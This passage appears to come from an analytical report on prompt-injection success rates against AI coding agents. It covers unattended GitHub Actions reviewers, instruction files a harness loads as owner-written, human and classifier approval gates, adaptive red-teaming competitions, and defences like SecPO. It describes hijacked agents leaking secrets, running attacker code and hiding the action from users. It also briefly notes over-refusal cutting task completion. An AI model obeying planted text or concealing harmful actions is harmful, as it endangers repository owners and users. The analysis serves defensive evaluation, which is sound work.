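CIPR's overall ASR, across all tasks and settings, is 23.5%. That number is an average of four very different rates with equal weights, and nobody's working week consists of equal parts of the four tasks. For any other workload, the expected rate is a weighted average:

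ASR for the workload = sum over tasks of (share of the task × ASR for the task)

Two invented workloads show how much this matters. In the first, a developer mostly asks an agent for bug fixes and features. In the second, an unattended agent mostly rebuilds projects and runs their tests, for example after each code change.

| Task | CIPR's ASR | Developer's workload | Unattended workload |
|---|---|---|---|
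| Run the tests | 45.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% | 10% | 25% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 30% | 5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 50% | 10% |
| **Expected ASR** | | **15.8%** | **35.1%** |

The rate more than doubles even though the agent, the model and the payload are the same. The mix can also change which agent looks safer. With CIPR's rates for OpenCode and Claude Code, attacks succeed slightly less often against OpenCode on the first workload (4.3% vs. 4.8%) and more often on the second (11.2% vs. 9.8%). These differences are too small to support a conclusion about either product, but a benchmark with a fixed mix would still have ranked one above the other.

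The mix of tasks that coding agents do in practice is only partly known, and it varies with the data studied. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) classifies 33,549 pull requests by five agents, with data up to August 2025. About 24% were bug fixes, 12% documentation and 7% tests. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), new features made up 43.0% of the same collection, while agents that commit code directly, usually from a developer's editor, tended toward bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) sorted 9,428 pull requests by topic and found that documentation, dependency management and testing were the most common tasks.

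These shares can't simply replace the invented weights. A pull request labelled "feature" records what the agent delivered, but not how many times it installed packages or ran the tests along the way. The shares also leave out work that ends without a pull request, such as a nightly test run. But the contrast between pull-request agents and editor agents supports the point that how people deploy an agent changes its mix of tasks.

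The average success rate also depends on how often an agent meets planted text through each delivery route. CARI's rates for GPT-5.4-mini average 17.3% if nine in ten planted texts are in documents and the rest are in diagnostic feedback, and 84.9% if those proportions are reversed. An agent that starts work after a build failure or an error will probably read more logs and diagnostics than one asked to explain a README, so a test that puts planted text only in documents could badly understate the risk to the first agent.

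Strictly, the weights should be shares of the runs in which the agent meets a payload, which can differ from shares of all runs. If payloads turned up ten times as often in the unattended agent's bug-fixing runs as in its other runs, perhaps because strangers write the bug reports, its expected ASR would fall from 35.1% to 22.6%, even though it would meet more attacks in total.

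## What changes when no developer starts or approves the agent's work?

Almost every rate so far comes from a run started by a developer or by a script standing in for one. When an event, a schedule or another agent starts the run, several conditions change at once, and some of the changes make an attack harder.

An attacker may be able to start the agent's run. If every new issue or pull request triggers the agent, it is almost certain to read the payload, because no developer has to ask about the issue or pull request first. The attacker can also run up the owner's bill. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found that one oversized pull request to an automated reviewer cost the repository's owner $1.11 at Claude Opus 4.7's prices when the agent complied, and $0.32 when it refused.

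When no developer approves the agent's work, nobody can refuse a command. This raises the risk by the share of harmful commands that a person would have stopped, and the evidence below suggests that this share is often small.

An unattended agent usually reads more text from outsiders. A developer might open a handful of strangers' bug reports in a week, while an agent that sorts incoming issues reads all of them. Each report is no more dangerous, but the agent has more chances to encounter an injection attack.

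Longer sessions also help the attacker. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so planted text can stay in the prompt for more steps before anyone looks. The text may also affect later runs, even ones that never open the original issue, if the agent copies it into its saved notes or into an instruction file that those runs load. None of the tests described here measures how often that happens.

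Tighter limits on the agent can reduce the risk of running it without a developer. A developer's laptop often holds cloud passwords and personal access keys and has open network access. An automated run can take place on a temporary machine, behind a firewall, with a credential for only one repository, and the owner can restrict who can start it by opening an issue. Owners don't always do this. In one set-up that Isbarov and colleagues tested, anybody could start the agent by commenting on an issue. A planted issue got Cline, an open-source coding agent running GPT-4o-mini, to list the owner's private repositories.

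### Live attacks on automated reviewers

The GitHub Actions service runs a project's automated jobs on a temporary machine when something happens in the repository. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files (the files that define these jobs) that refer to Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude Code in GitHub Actions.

To test such set-ups, Isbarov and colleagues built a framework that creates a new repository for each trial, installs a real workflow, plants the payload and triggers the event. After each run, it checks GitHub's own records for the result the attacker wanted, such as a secret in a public comment, and deletes the repository. Separate accounts can play the owner and the attacker, which matters because GitHub gives a stranger's pull request fewer rights than a colleague's. Attacks meant only to make the reviewer overlook a flaw leave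 no such record, so a model judge scores them, and the researchers checked every verdict they report.

An attacker can put the payload in the description of a pull request or issue, which the workflow passes to the agent. The attacker can also add an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, to a pull request's changes. When the workflow downloads those changes for the agent to review, the harness loads the file as if the project's owner had written it.

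The table gives the number of attacks that worked out of the number tried, leaving out attacks on the owner's bill:

| Model | Payload in a description | Payload in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
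| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Attacks placed in instruction files succeeded against seven of the nine models, although six of the nine resisted every attack placed in a description. In 10 of 14 matched comparisons on the seven vulnerable models, the same payload succeeded in the file and failed in the description. Even if a model has learned to distrust requests from strangers, that doesn't help when the harness presents a stranger's request as the owner's.

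Isbarov and colleagues tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow and counted 15 as successes, meaning that the attack worked on at least one of the models tried. Counting only the newest model tried in each combination gives 8 successes, four of which are attacks that increase the owner's bill. The lower figure is the better guide to current agents, though even these models have successors by now, and the vendors may have changed their products after the researchers informed them.

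On GitHub, the attack succeeded in either all five runs of each combination or none. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still reaches 43.4% when no run succeeds. But on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten rewordings of each of two payloads gave the same results as the originals, which suggests that the outcomes don't depend on exact wording.

It is less clear how well the tests represent a stranger's attack on a default installation. Under the ordinary trigger, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from a stranger's pull request, so the researchers switched the Gemini workflow to a riskier trigger that makes the secrets available. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Claude and Codex review workflows stayed on the ordinary trigger, and the paper doesn't explain how those agents got the model keys they need when a pull request came from outside.

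Isbarov and colleagues also tested tighter limits against the nine pull-request attacks, all of which had worked on at least one unprotected workflow. Restricting the agent's commands, removing Markdown files from the proposed changes and no longer leaving a credential on disk reduced the number of successful attacks to two, but also broke one of five ordinary review tasks. A filter that ran the agent only for known contributors stopped all nine attacks by itself, but it denied automated review to everyone else, which many public projects would find hard to accept.

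### 13,392 workflow files

Live tests are slow, so they cover few set-ups. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses static analysis, which examines files without running them. The tool traces text that a stranger can write, such as the body of an issue, to a model's prompt. It then looks for an agent with tools that could act on the text, or for a later script that acts on the model's answer. Finally, it discards cases where a rule prevents strangers from starting the run.

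Of 13,392 workflows, 881 contained such a path. In 362 of those, an effective rule blocked strangers. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all workflows.

Most of the 496 don't involve a coding agent. In 393 of them, the workflow uses AI Inference, a GitHub component that sends text to a model and returns its answer. The danger there is that a script acts on the answer without checking it, for example by applying labels to an issue. In the other 103, planted text reaches an agent that has its own tools.

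The share of exploitable workflows also differs enormously between components:

| Component | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Run Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The Claude and Codex components have built-in controls on who can start the agent, but the other two had none when Wang and colleagues examined them. This probably explains much of the gap, although people may also use the components for different jobs. Few owners add their own checks, and 306 of the 362 workflows that blocked strangers relied entirely on the component's controls. For an unattended agent, the vendor's default controls on who can start a run may therefore matter as much as the model's resistance to injection.

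### Do most reported attacks fail in practice?

GitInject argues that most reported attacks on such workflows would fail against a real repository. For an attack to succeed, an outsider must be able to start the run, the payload must reach the model, the model must obey it, and the agent's credentials and network access must allow real damage. Static analysis can partly check the first two conditions, but it can't show how the model will behave or everything GitHub does at run time.

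One of the team's failures supports this. The team tried a model-generated attack on a workflow that repairs failed builds, with the payload hidden in a build log. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account, but the workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's account, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves blank in that case. In a simulation without that detail, the attack would have looked like a serious vulnerability.

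Simulations can also miss attacks that work. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded live. AgentDojo predicted four of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success in eight of the 55 failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted no successes at all. They still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because predicting failure every time was correct for 55 of the 69 combinations. In several of the missed attacks, a real machine held a credential the agent could read, while the simulated command line returned nothing.

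These miss rates don't apply to simulations in general. Six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison relied on details of a live machine that the simulators were not built to reproduce. The comparison is good evidence that the omission can change the result, but a different set of attacks could have produced a much lower miss rate.

The claim that most reported attacks fail is harder to establish. In GitInject's tests, only 8 of 23 combinations failed on every model, although 15 failed on the newest one tried. The researchers developed most of these attacks themselves, so they aren't a sample of what others report. The 55 failures out of 69 don't establish the claim either, because the researchers included attacks that they knew a live system would block. Testing the claim would require live attacks on a random sample of reported vulnerabilities, such as Wang and colleagues' 496, and neither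 study did this.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that some of the paths they found may be hard to exploit because of a repository's policies, missing secrets or failed runs. Maintainers accepted or fixed the problem in 24 of the 26 responses received, which supports the findings. But the team had formally reported 85 cases, so most had brought no reply, and a maintainer may well fix an easy problem without proof that an attack works. At least one injection through an issue did lead to an unauthorised software release, in the case known as Clinejection. The 496 are best read as a count of openings, and it isn't known how many of them an attacker could use.

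### What a person's approval is worth

GitHub lets a project require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's pull request starts any job. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval blocks every attack they tested, but once a maintainer approves, the project is as exposed as it would be without the requirement. The protection therefore depends on whether the maintainer notices the payload before approving.

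The most direct evidence on whether people notice injected instructions is discouraging, but it comes from a small study. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) introduces ReadSecBench, a set of 500 README files with planted instructions. In its user study, 15 people each reviewed three of the files, and nobody identified an injected instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. In three reviews, the participant vaguely sensed something inappropriate but didn't pick out the injection.

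However, the researchers asked for comments on clarity and completeness and deliberately didn't mention security, to imitate ordinary reading. The participants came from one university, and none of them saw a permission prompt or had to decide whether to run a command. The result is therefore little guide to how often a maintainer who is looking for attacks would detect them. Even for readers like these, the true detection rate could be up to about 20%, given no detections among 15 people.

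There is better data on how often users approve single commands, though most of it comes from a company that sells an alternative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, a little below the later figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because it seems unsafe.

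In the experiment where paid testers stopped 143 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, they seemed to block fewer as they tired. According to Anthropic, they blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and shouldn't count as evidence of trust.

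*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention gets depleted, and finds that sending that reviewer more decisions can make a guard less safe. The researchers didn't observe real reviewers, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

Even alert reviewers may lack the information they need. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that paper examined. In 80, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run the tests in one of Zhu and colleagues' poisoned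 repositories would look just as harmless. More generally, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

If a reviewer stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, removing the reviewer raises the number that get through from 86.4 to 100 in every 100, an increase of about 16%. If the reviewer stops only 5%, the rate seen late in long sessions, the increase is about 5%. These figures suggest that having a developer who clicks through prompts all day isn't much safer than having no developer. A careful reviewer with production systems at stake might stop far more commands, so the figures probably understate what approval can achieve at its best.

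### When a classifier approves instead

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that users who tire of approving a commercial agent's actions can often only leave approval to a model, over which they may have little or no control.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a filter scans tool outputs and adds a warning to anything suspicious before the agent reads it. A separate classifier reviews the agent's actions. The harness gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, so a payload in a file can't influence it directly. The classifier also checks work that one agent hands to another, because the receiving agent treats the instruction as its user's, and a hijacked task could look fully authorised.

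Hiding the outside text from the classifier can make it miss an attack. If a developer asks the agent to run the tests and the test file contains harmful code, the classifier receives only the request and a command that matches it, so it would probably approve the command.

Measured error rates depend heavily on what the classifier had to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports its main figures, which appear in the last row of this table:

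| What auto mode had to stop | Number of cases | Share missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| The dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks in real coding sessions, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Anthropic, from tests with Apollo Research |
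| Actions in ambiguous tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% | Machine Heart |

The 17% comes from about nine misses and has a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The 81% is high partly because many risky actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Both figures describe an agent that went too far on its own, with no attacker involved, so neither can stand in for an injection success rate. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls at Anthropic.

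In the Trajectory Labs test, which gave the agents web browser tools, no injection attack succeeded against auto mode. However, an attack designed for the target could still succeed even if a fixed set of attacks fails. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that text planted in a third-party codebase could lead Claude Code (versions 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (version 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5) to run malicious code in their automatic approval modes.

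Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the researchers informed both companies, but it includes no response from either and no success rate. The demonstration is compatible with Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successes, because a demonstration only has to work once and its designers can tailor it to get past the classifier.

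After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode normally turns to the user, but in a run without a user interface it ends the process. Ending the process limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying, though an attacker who only wants to stop the job might trigger the blocks deliberately.

### Fifty payloads and one agent

An agent that resists most attacks can still be at high risk if it encounters enough of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of a developer's agent sessions contain a payload, and that the attack succeeds in 85% of those sessions. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.85 × 0.02, or 1.7% per session. Now suppose that an unattended agent obeys only 10% of payloads but encounters 50 independent ones. The probability that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%.

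Much of that contrast comes from comparing one session with a long period of operation. If the unattended agent also met a payload in 2% of its runs, it would need about 2,500 runs to meet 50, or about 15 weeks of hourly runs. Over 2,500 sessions, a developer would face more than 40 successful attacks on average, compared with five for the unattended agent. In this example, the unattended agent is safer per exposure and per run, but it is still almost certain to be hijacked eventually because it runs so often.

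The 99.5% also assumes that the payloads are independent, and in practice many would resemble one another. GitInject's results suggest how much that could matter, since repeated runs on GitHub always agreed and the rewordings behaved like the originals. If attackers copy a payload from each other, an agent that resists the first copy will probably resist the rest. The table below assumes that payloads in the same group always succeed or fail together:

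| How the 50 payloads are related | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 − 0.9^50 | 99.5% |
| Ten groups of five | 1 − 0.9^10 | 65.1% |
| Five groups of ten | 1 − 0.9^5 | 41.0% |
| Fifty copies of one payload | 1 − 0.9 | 10.0% |

Dependence bunches the successes together without changing their average number, which is five in every row. In the last row, the agent has a 90% chance of resisting all 50 payloads and a 10% chance of obeying all 50.

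Tighter permissions also reduce the average number of harmful actions. If the harness allowed the harmful action only one in ten times the agent obeyed, the average would fall from five to 0.5. With 50 independent payloads, the chance of at least one harmful action would fall from 99.5% to 39.5%.

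## How much does the rate rise when attackers adapt and try again?

In the example of 50 payloads, each payload is a fixed text that the agent either obeys or resists, but a real attacker can see that a payload failed, rewrite it and try again.

A benchmark with a fixed list of payloads can't measure how much the rate rises when attackers adapt. Its payloads are often public by the time a new model comes out, and the developer may have trained the model on them or on similar ones. A low rate then shows mainly that the model resists old attacks. An adaptive attacker typically sends payloads, looks at what the agent did, and rewrites the ones that came closest to the goal, either by hand or with a second language model. The attacker may also design payloads against a known defence.

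The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same product. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks tuned on an older Claude model never succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode with Opus 5. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. Rehberger's attack used a web page that contained no instructions to do anything harmful. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent took a series of reasonable-looking steps and ended up running the attacker's code.

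Rehberger's sample was small. If he had succeeded in seven of ten tries, for instance, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 40% to 89%. He also tested only one scenario, which he built to succeed, so his rate is a poor guide to how often an arbitrary payload works.

### The US government experiments of January 2025

The best-known measurement of this effect is now out of date. CAISI used AgentDojo to test agents running the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The agents were simulated office assistants, not coding agents. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest attack in AgentDojo's existing set hijacked it 11% of the time.

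CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one environment, Workspace, and tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and because the test tasks were held back, the rise can't come from fitting payloads to those tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the victim's set-up in detail.

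In CAISI's second experiment, repetition alone raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and tried each attack 25 times. The formula for repeated attempts predicts nearly 100% because it assumes every case has the same chance of success.

A mix of easy and hard cases can account for the shortfall. Suppose the attack never works in a fifth of the cases and works 71% of the time on each try in the rest. The average success rate is then 57% after one try and 80% after 25, which matches both of CAISI's figures. The real success rates surely varied more than this, but in many of the cases where all 25 tries failed, the chance of success per try must have been very low. Even with a 10% chance per try, all 25 tries would fail in only about 7% of cases.

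Resending the same payload therefore mostly adds successes in cases where it already had a fair chance of working, but a new payload can succeed where the old one had almost no chance.

### 464 people against 13 models

A public competition run by the company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes, shows more broadly what human attackers can do, though its models date from 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results with researchers from the US and UK institutes and several AI developers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

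The participants broke every model, but whether a model was ever broken is a weak test of its security when there are this many attempts. About 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, which is about 60 successes. Even if each attempt had only a one in 12,000 chance of success, there would have been a 63% chance of at least one success. The number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded distinguishes the models better. In the final results, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

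A per-attempt rate also averages over everything participants tried, including their early guesses. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. For an attacker who already has a working payload, the success rate per attempt against such a model may therefore be closer to 50% than 0.5%.

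The researchers have a good reason to call their rates an upper bound. Participants could read the whole conversation before the payload and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and a real attacker usually lacks these advantages. But the average also includes beginners' failures. A few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, and their own rates must have been higher than the average.

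### Why an attack had to stay hidden

To win, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then leave no sign of it in the final response. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only that response. If the agent mentions a strange instruction, the user can still undo the damage. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model judge scored the response for concealment.

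Counting only attempts that also pass the judge lowers the measured rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the published figures imply that about 53% of those also passed the judge, for a measured rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the attempts in which it carried out the action also passed the judge, so its measured rate of 0.5% implies that it did so in roughly 2% of all attempts.

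The higher rates, 16% and 2%, are more relevant when an agent works unattended and nobody reads its final message, because the attack doesn't need to be concealed.

### The coding scenarios

Fifteen of the competition's 41 scenarios involved coding agents. The organisers copied real open-source repositories, continued conversations from real coding tools, and let participants write in places such as code comments, configuration files or pull request descriptions. In one type of scenario, the user asks for a bug fix and the attacker tries to get a backdoor into the code instead.

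Attacks succeeded in 2.51% of coding attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a graphical interface and 4.82% for agents with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may be lower because the conversations resemble the material developers use in safety training. The difference could also reflect which scenarios participants focused on. Each trial began with the payload already in the agent's context and ended after one turn, so the 2.51% doesn't account for how likely an agent is to encounter a payload or what it might do later in a long session.

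### Payloads from strong and weak models

The competition also shows that the success rate of a fixed list of attacks depends on which model those attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

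A researcher who collects payloads on a cheap open model and then tests a strong commercial one may thus record a success rate of zero, which is little evidence that the model is secure. An attacker has an incentive to develop payloads on the most resistant model available instead. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because they show what dedicated attackers can find against models that already resist the known attacks.

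### What developers publish about their own models

Some developers now report attack success rates after several attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions. It includes Opus 4.5, from 2025, for historical context.

| Model and test | Safeguards | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
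| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, coding | Off | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 0.0% | 0.0% after 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, graphical interface | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
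| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The coding figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, and CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces them. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. VentureBeat gives the figures for the graphical interface and adds that Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%. The coding rate was already zero without safeguards, so the test couldn't show whether safeguards would help against a better attack.

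In every row with any successes, the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, as in CAISI's experiment. The gap is small after a few attempts but large after many. On the Gray Swan benchmark, for example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 33.6% after ten attempts, compared with the formula's 38%. After 100 attempts, the formula's rate is 36 percentage points too high.

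Coding looks far safer than graphical interfaces in the Opus 4.6 results. However, the zero success rate after 200 attempts applies only to the attack method Anthropic used, and later attacks on Claude Code show how little such a result can guarantee. The result is still good evidence of progress since Opus 4.5, which was given the same kind of test.

For newer models, the available figures mostly cover agents in general, and the two results below are not specific to coding. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful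 attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In the summary, Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so the injection results don't fully describe its behaviour as an agent.

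OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol, the most capable version, in an update of August 3, 2026. In the tests of indirect injection, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These averages combine OpenAI's test environments, so they aren't rates for a coding agent.

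Sol is the least resistant of the three versions on OpenAI's tests but the most resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. The differences in OpenAI's figures are small, but a buyer choosing between the versions would reach opposite conclusions about Sol depending on which results they used.

OpenAI's safety overview claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Jailbreak results can't substitute for an injection rate, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. With Sol, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to an injection test in which no attack succeeds.

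A model with a low attack success rate may also be less useful. *SecPO*, the October 2026 study of training against injection, found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The study attributes much of this gap to excessive refusals. The gap is only eight of 60 tasks, so it could partly be chance.

### A defence that worked only on the old attacks

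SecPO also gives a clear example of a defence that loses its effect when attackers adapt. The researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B with an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, which teaches a model to prefer answering the user over obeying the payload. They attacked it with AgentDojo's fixed payloads and then with an adaptive search, in which another model proposed and improved payloads for up to 800 attempts per case:

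| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed payloads | Adaptive search, up to 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign removed more than 90% of successful attacks when the payloads were fixed. Under adaptive search it removed about 3%, a difference of two cases in a test of 80. In the last column, both the payloads and the number of attempts change, so the results can't separate the effect of adapting the attack from the effect of making more attempts. Even so, the fixed test would clearly have misled anyone who relied on it to choose a defence.

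The researchers trace the weakness to two features of the earlier Meta-SecAlign training. It uses simple, prewritten attacks, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is meant to keep the model useful, but the original model obeys payloads.

SecPO changes both. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight payloads in each of 30 rounds, a judge scores them, and the strongest of the 240 goes into the training set. SecPO then trains the model to respond more like the original model does when given the same material without the payload.

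Both changes seem to lower the success rate. On SEP, a test of instruction-following, the adaptive search succeeded in 93.7% of cases against Meta-SecAlign. Training on stronger attacks cut this to 60.9%, and the new target cut it further to 13.3%. The test attacks came from different methods than the training attacks, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to resist one kind of attack.

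The 8.8% on AgentDojo is seven cases out of 80, with a 95% Wilson interval from 4% to 17%. For the attacks that still succeeded, SecPO also raised the average number of queries to the target model from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90.

These averages leave out failed searches, which an attacker also pays for. If each of the 73 failed searches used all 800 attempts, the seven successes took about 60,000 queries in total, or about 8,600 each. The same calculation gives about 300 queries per success for the weaker models, so by this measure SecPO raises the attacker's effort more than 25-fold. Still, $34.90 is very little to pay for a working attack on a company's cloud credentials, especially if the same payload works on other victims.

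Coding agents may be a harder case for this kind of training. SecPO assumes that the harness labels each text as trusted or untrusted and that the model should never obey untrusted text. But a coding agent often has to follow setup instructions in a stranger's README. In one attack that still worked, a README presented an extra piece of insecure code as necessary for the tests to pass. The model wrote and ran the code, and also completed the user's task.

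The researchers have released a cheaper version of the adaptive search, which can cover all 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200, so cost is no longer a good reason to test a defence only on fixed payloads.

### How many tries before somebody notices?

The tests above allow anywhere from one attempt to 800. How many a real attacker can make depends on where they practise. Attempts against the victim's agent risk discovery, but an attacker can also install the same product and rehearse on a private copy of a public repository, where the victim can't see them. The vendor might notice these attempts on its servers, but not if the attacker rehearses on an open-weight model and relies on the payload also working on the product's model.

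A simple model shows how much rehearsal matters. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that somebody notices a failed one, and suppose that the first discovery ends the attack. An unnoticed failure just leads to another try, so

P(success before discovery) = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

The table uses a success rate of 0.5% for an unrehearsed payload, which is what participants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, and 50% for a rehearsed one, which is roughly the lower end of the rerun results for the Claude and GPT models. The lowest value of d comes from CodeIPI, where agents told the user about one of the 149 failed attacks. The other two values of d are assumptions.

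| Chance that somebody notices a failed try | Unrehearsed payload | Rehearsed payload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 43% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 67% |

Alerts are a strong defence against an attacker who has to experiment on the victim, but a much weaker one against an attacker who arrives with a payload that already works. At a detection rate of 10%, an attacker who has to experiment gets about ten failures on average before somebody notices. The model overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it treats every try as equally likely to succeed, whereas the developers' figures show that hundreds of tries can fail in some scenarios.

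Unattended agents probably give attackers more tries. An outsider who can start a run by opening an issue can do so repeatedly, and a public reply from the agent may show how close the attempt came. Outsiders can't start runs or see replies when a developer runs the agent at a keyboard. An attacker with a live backend may also get several tries within one run. Claude Code ends an unattended run after repeated blocks, but the attacker can start another by opening a new issue.

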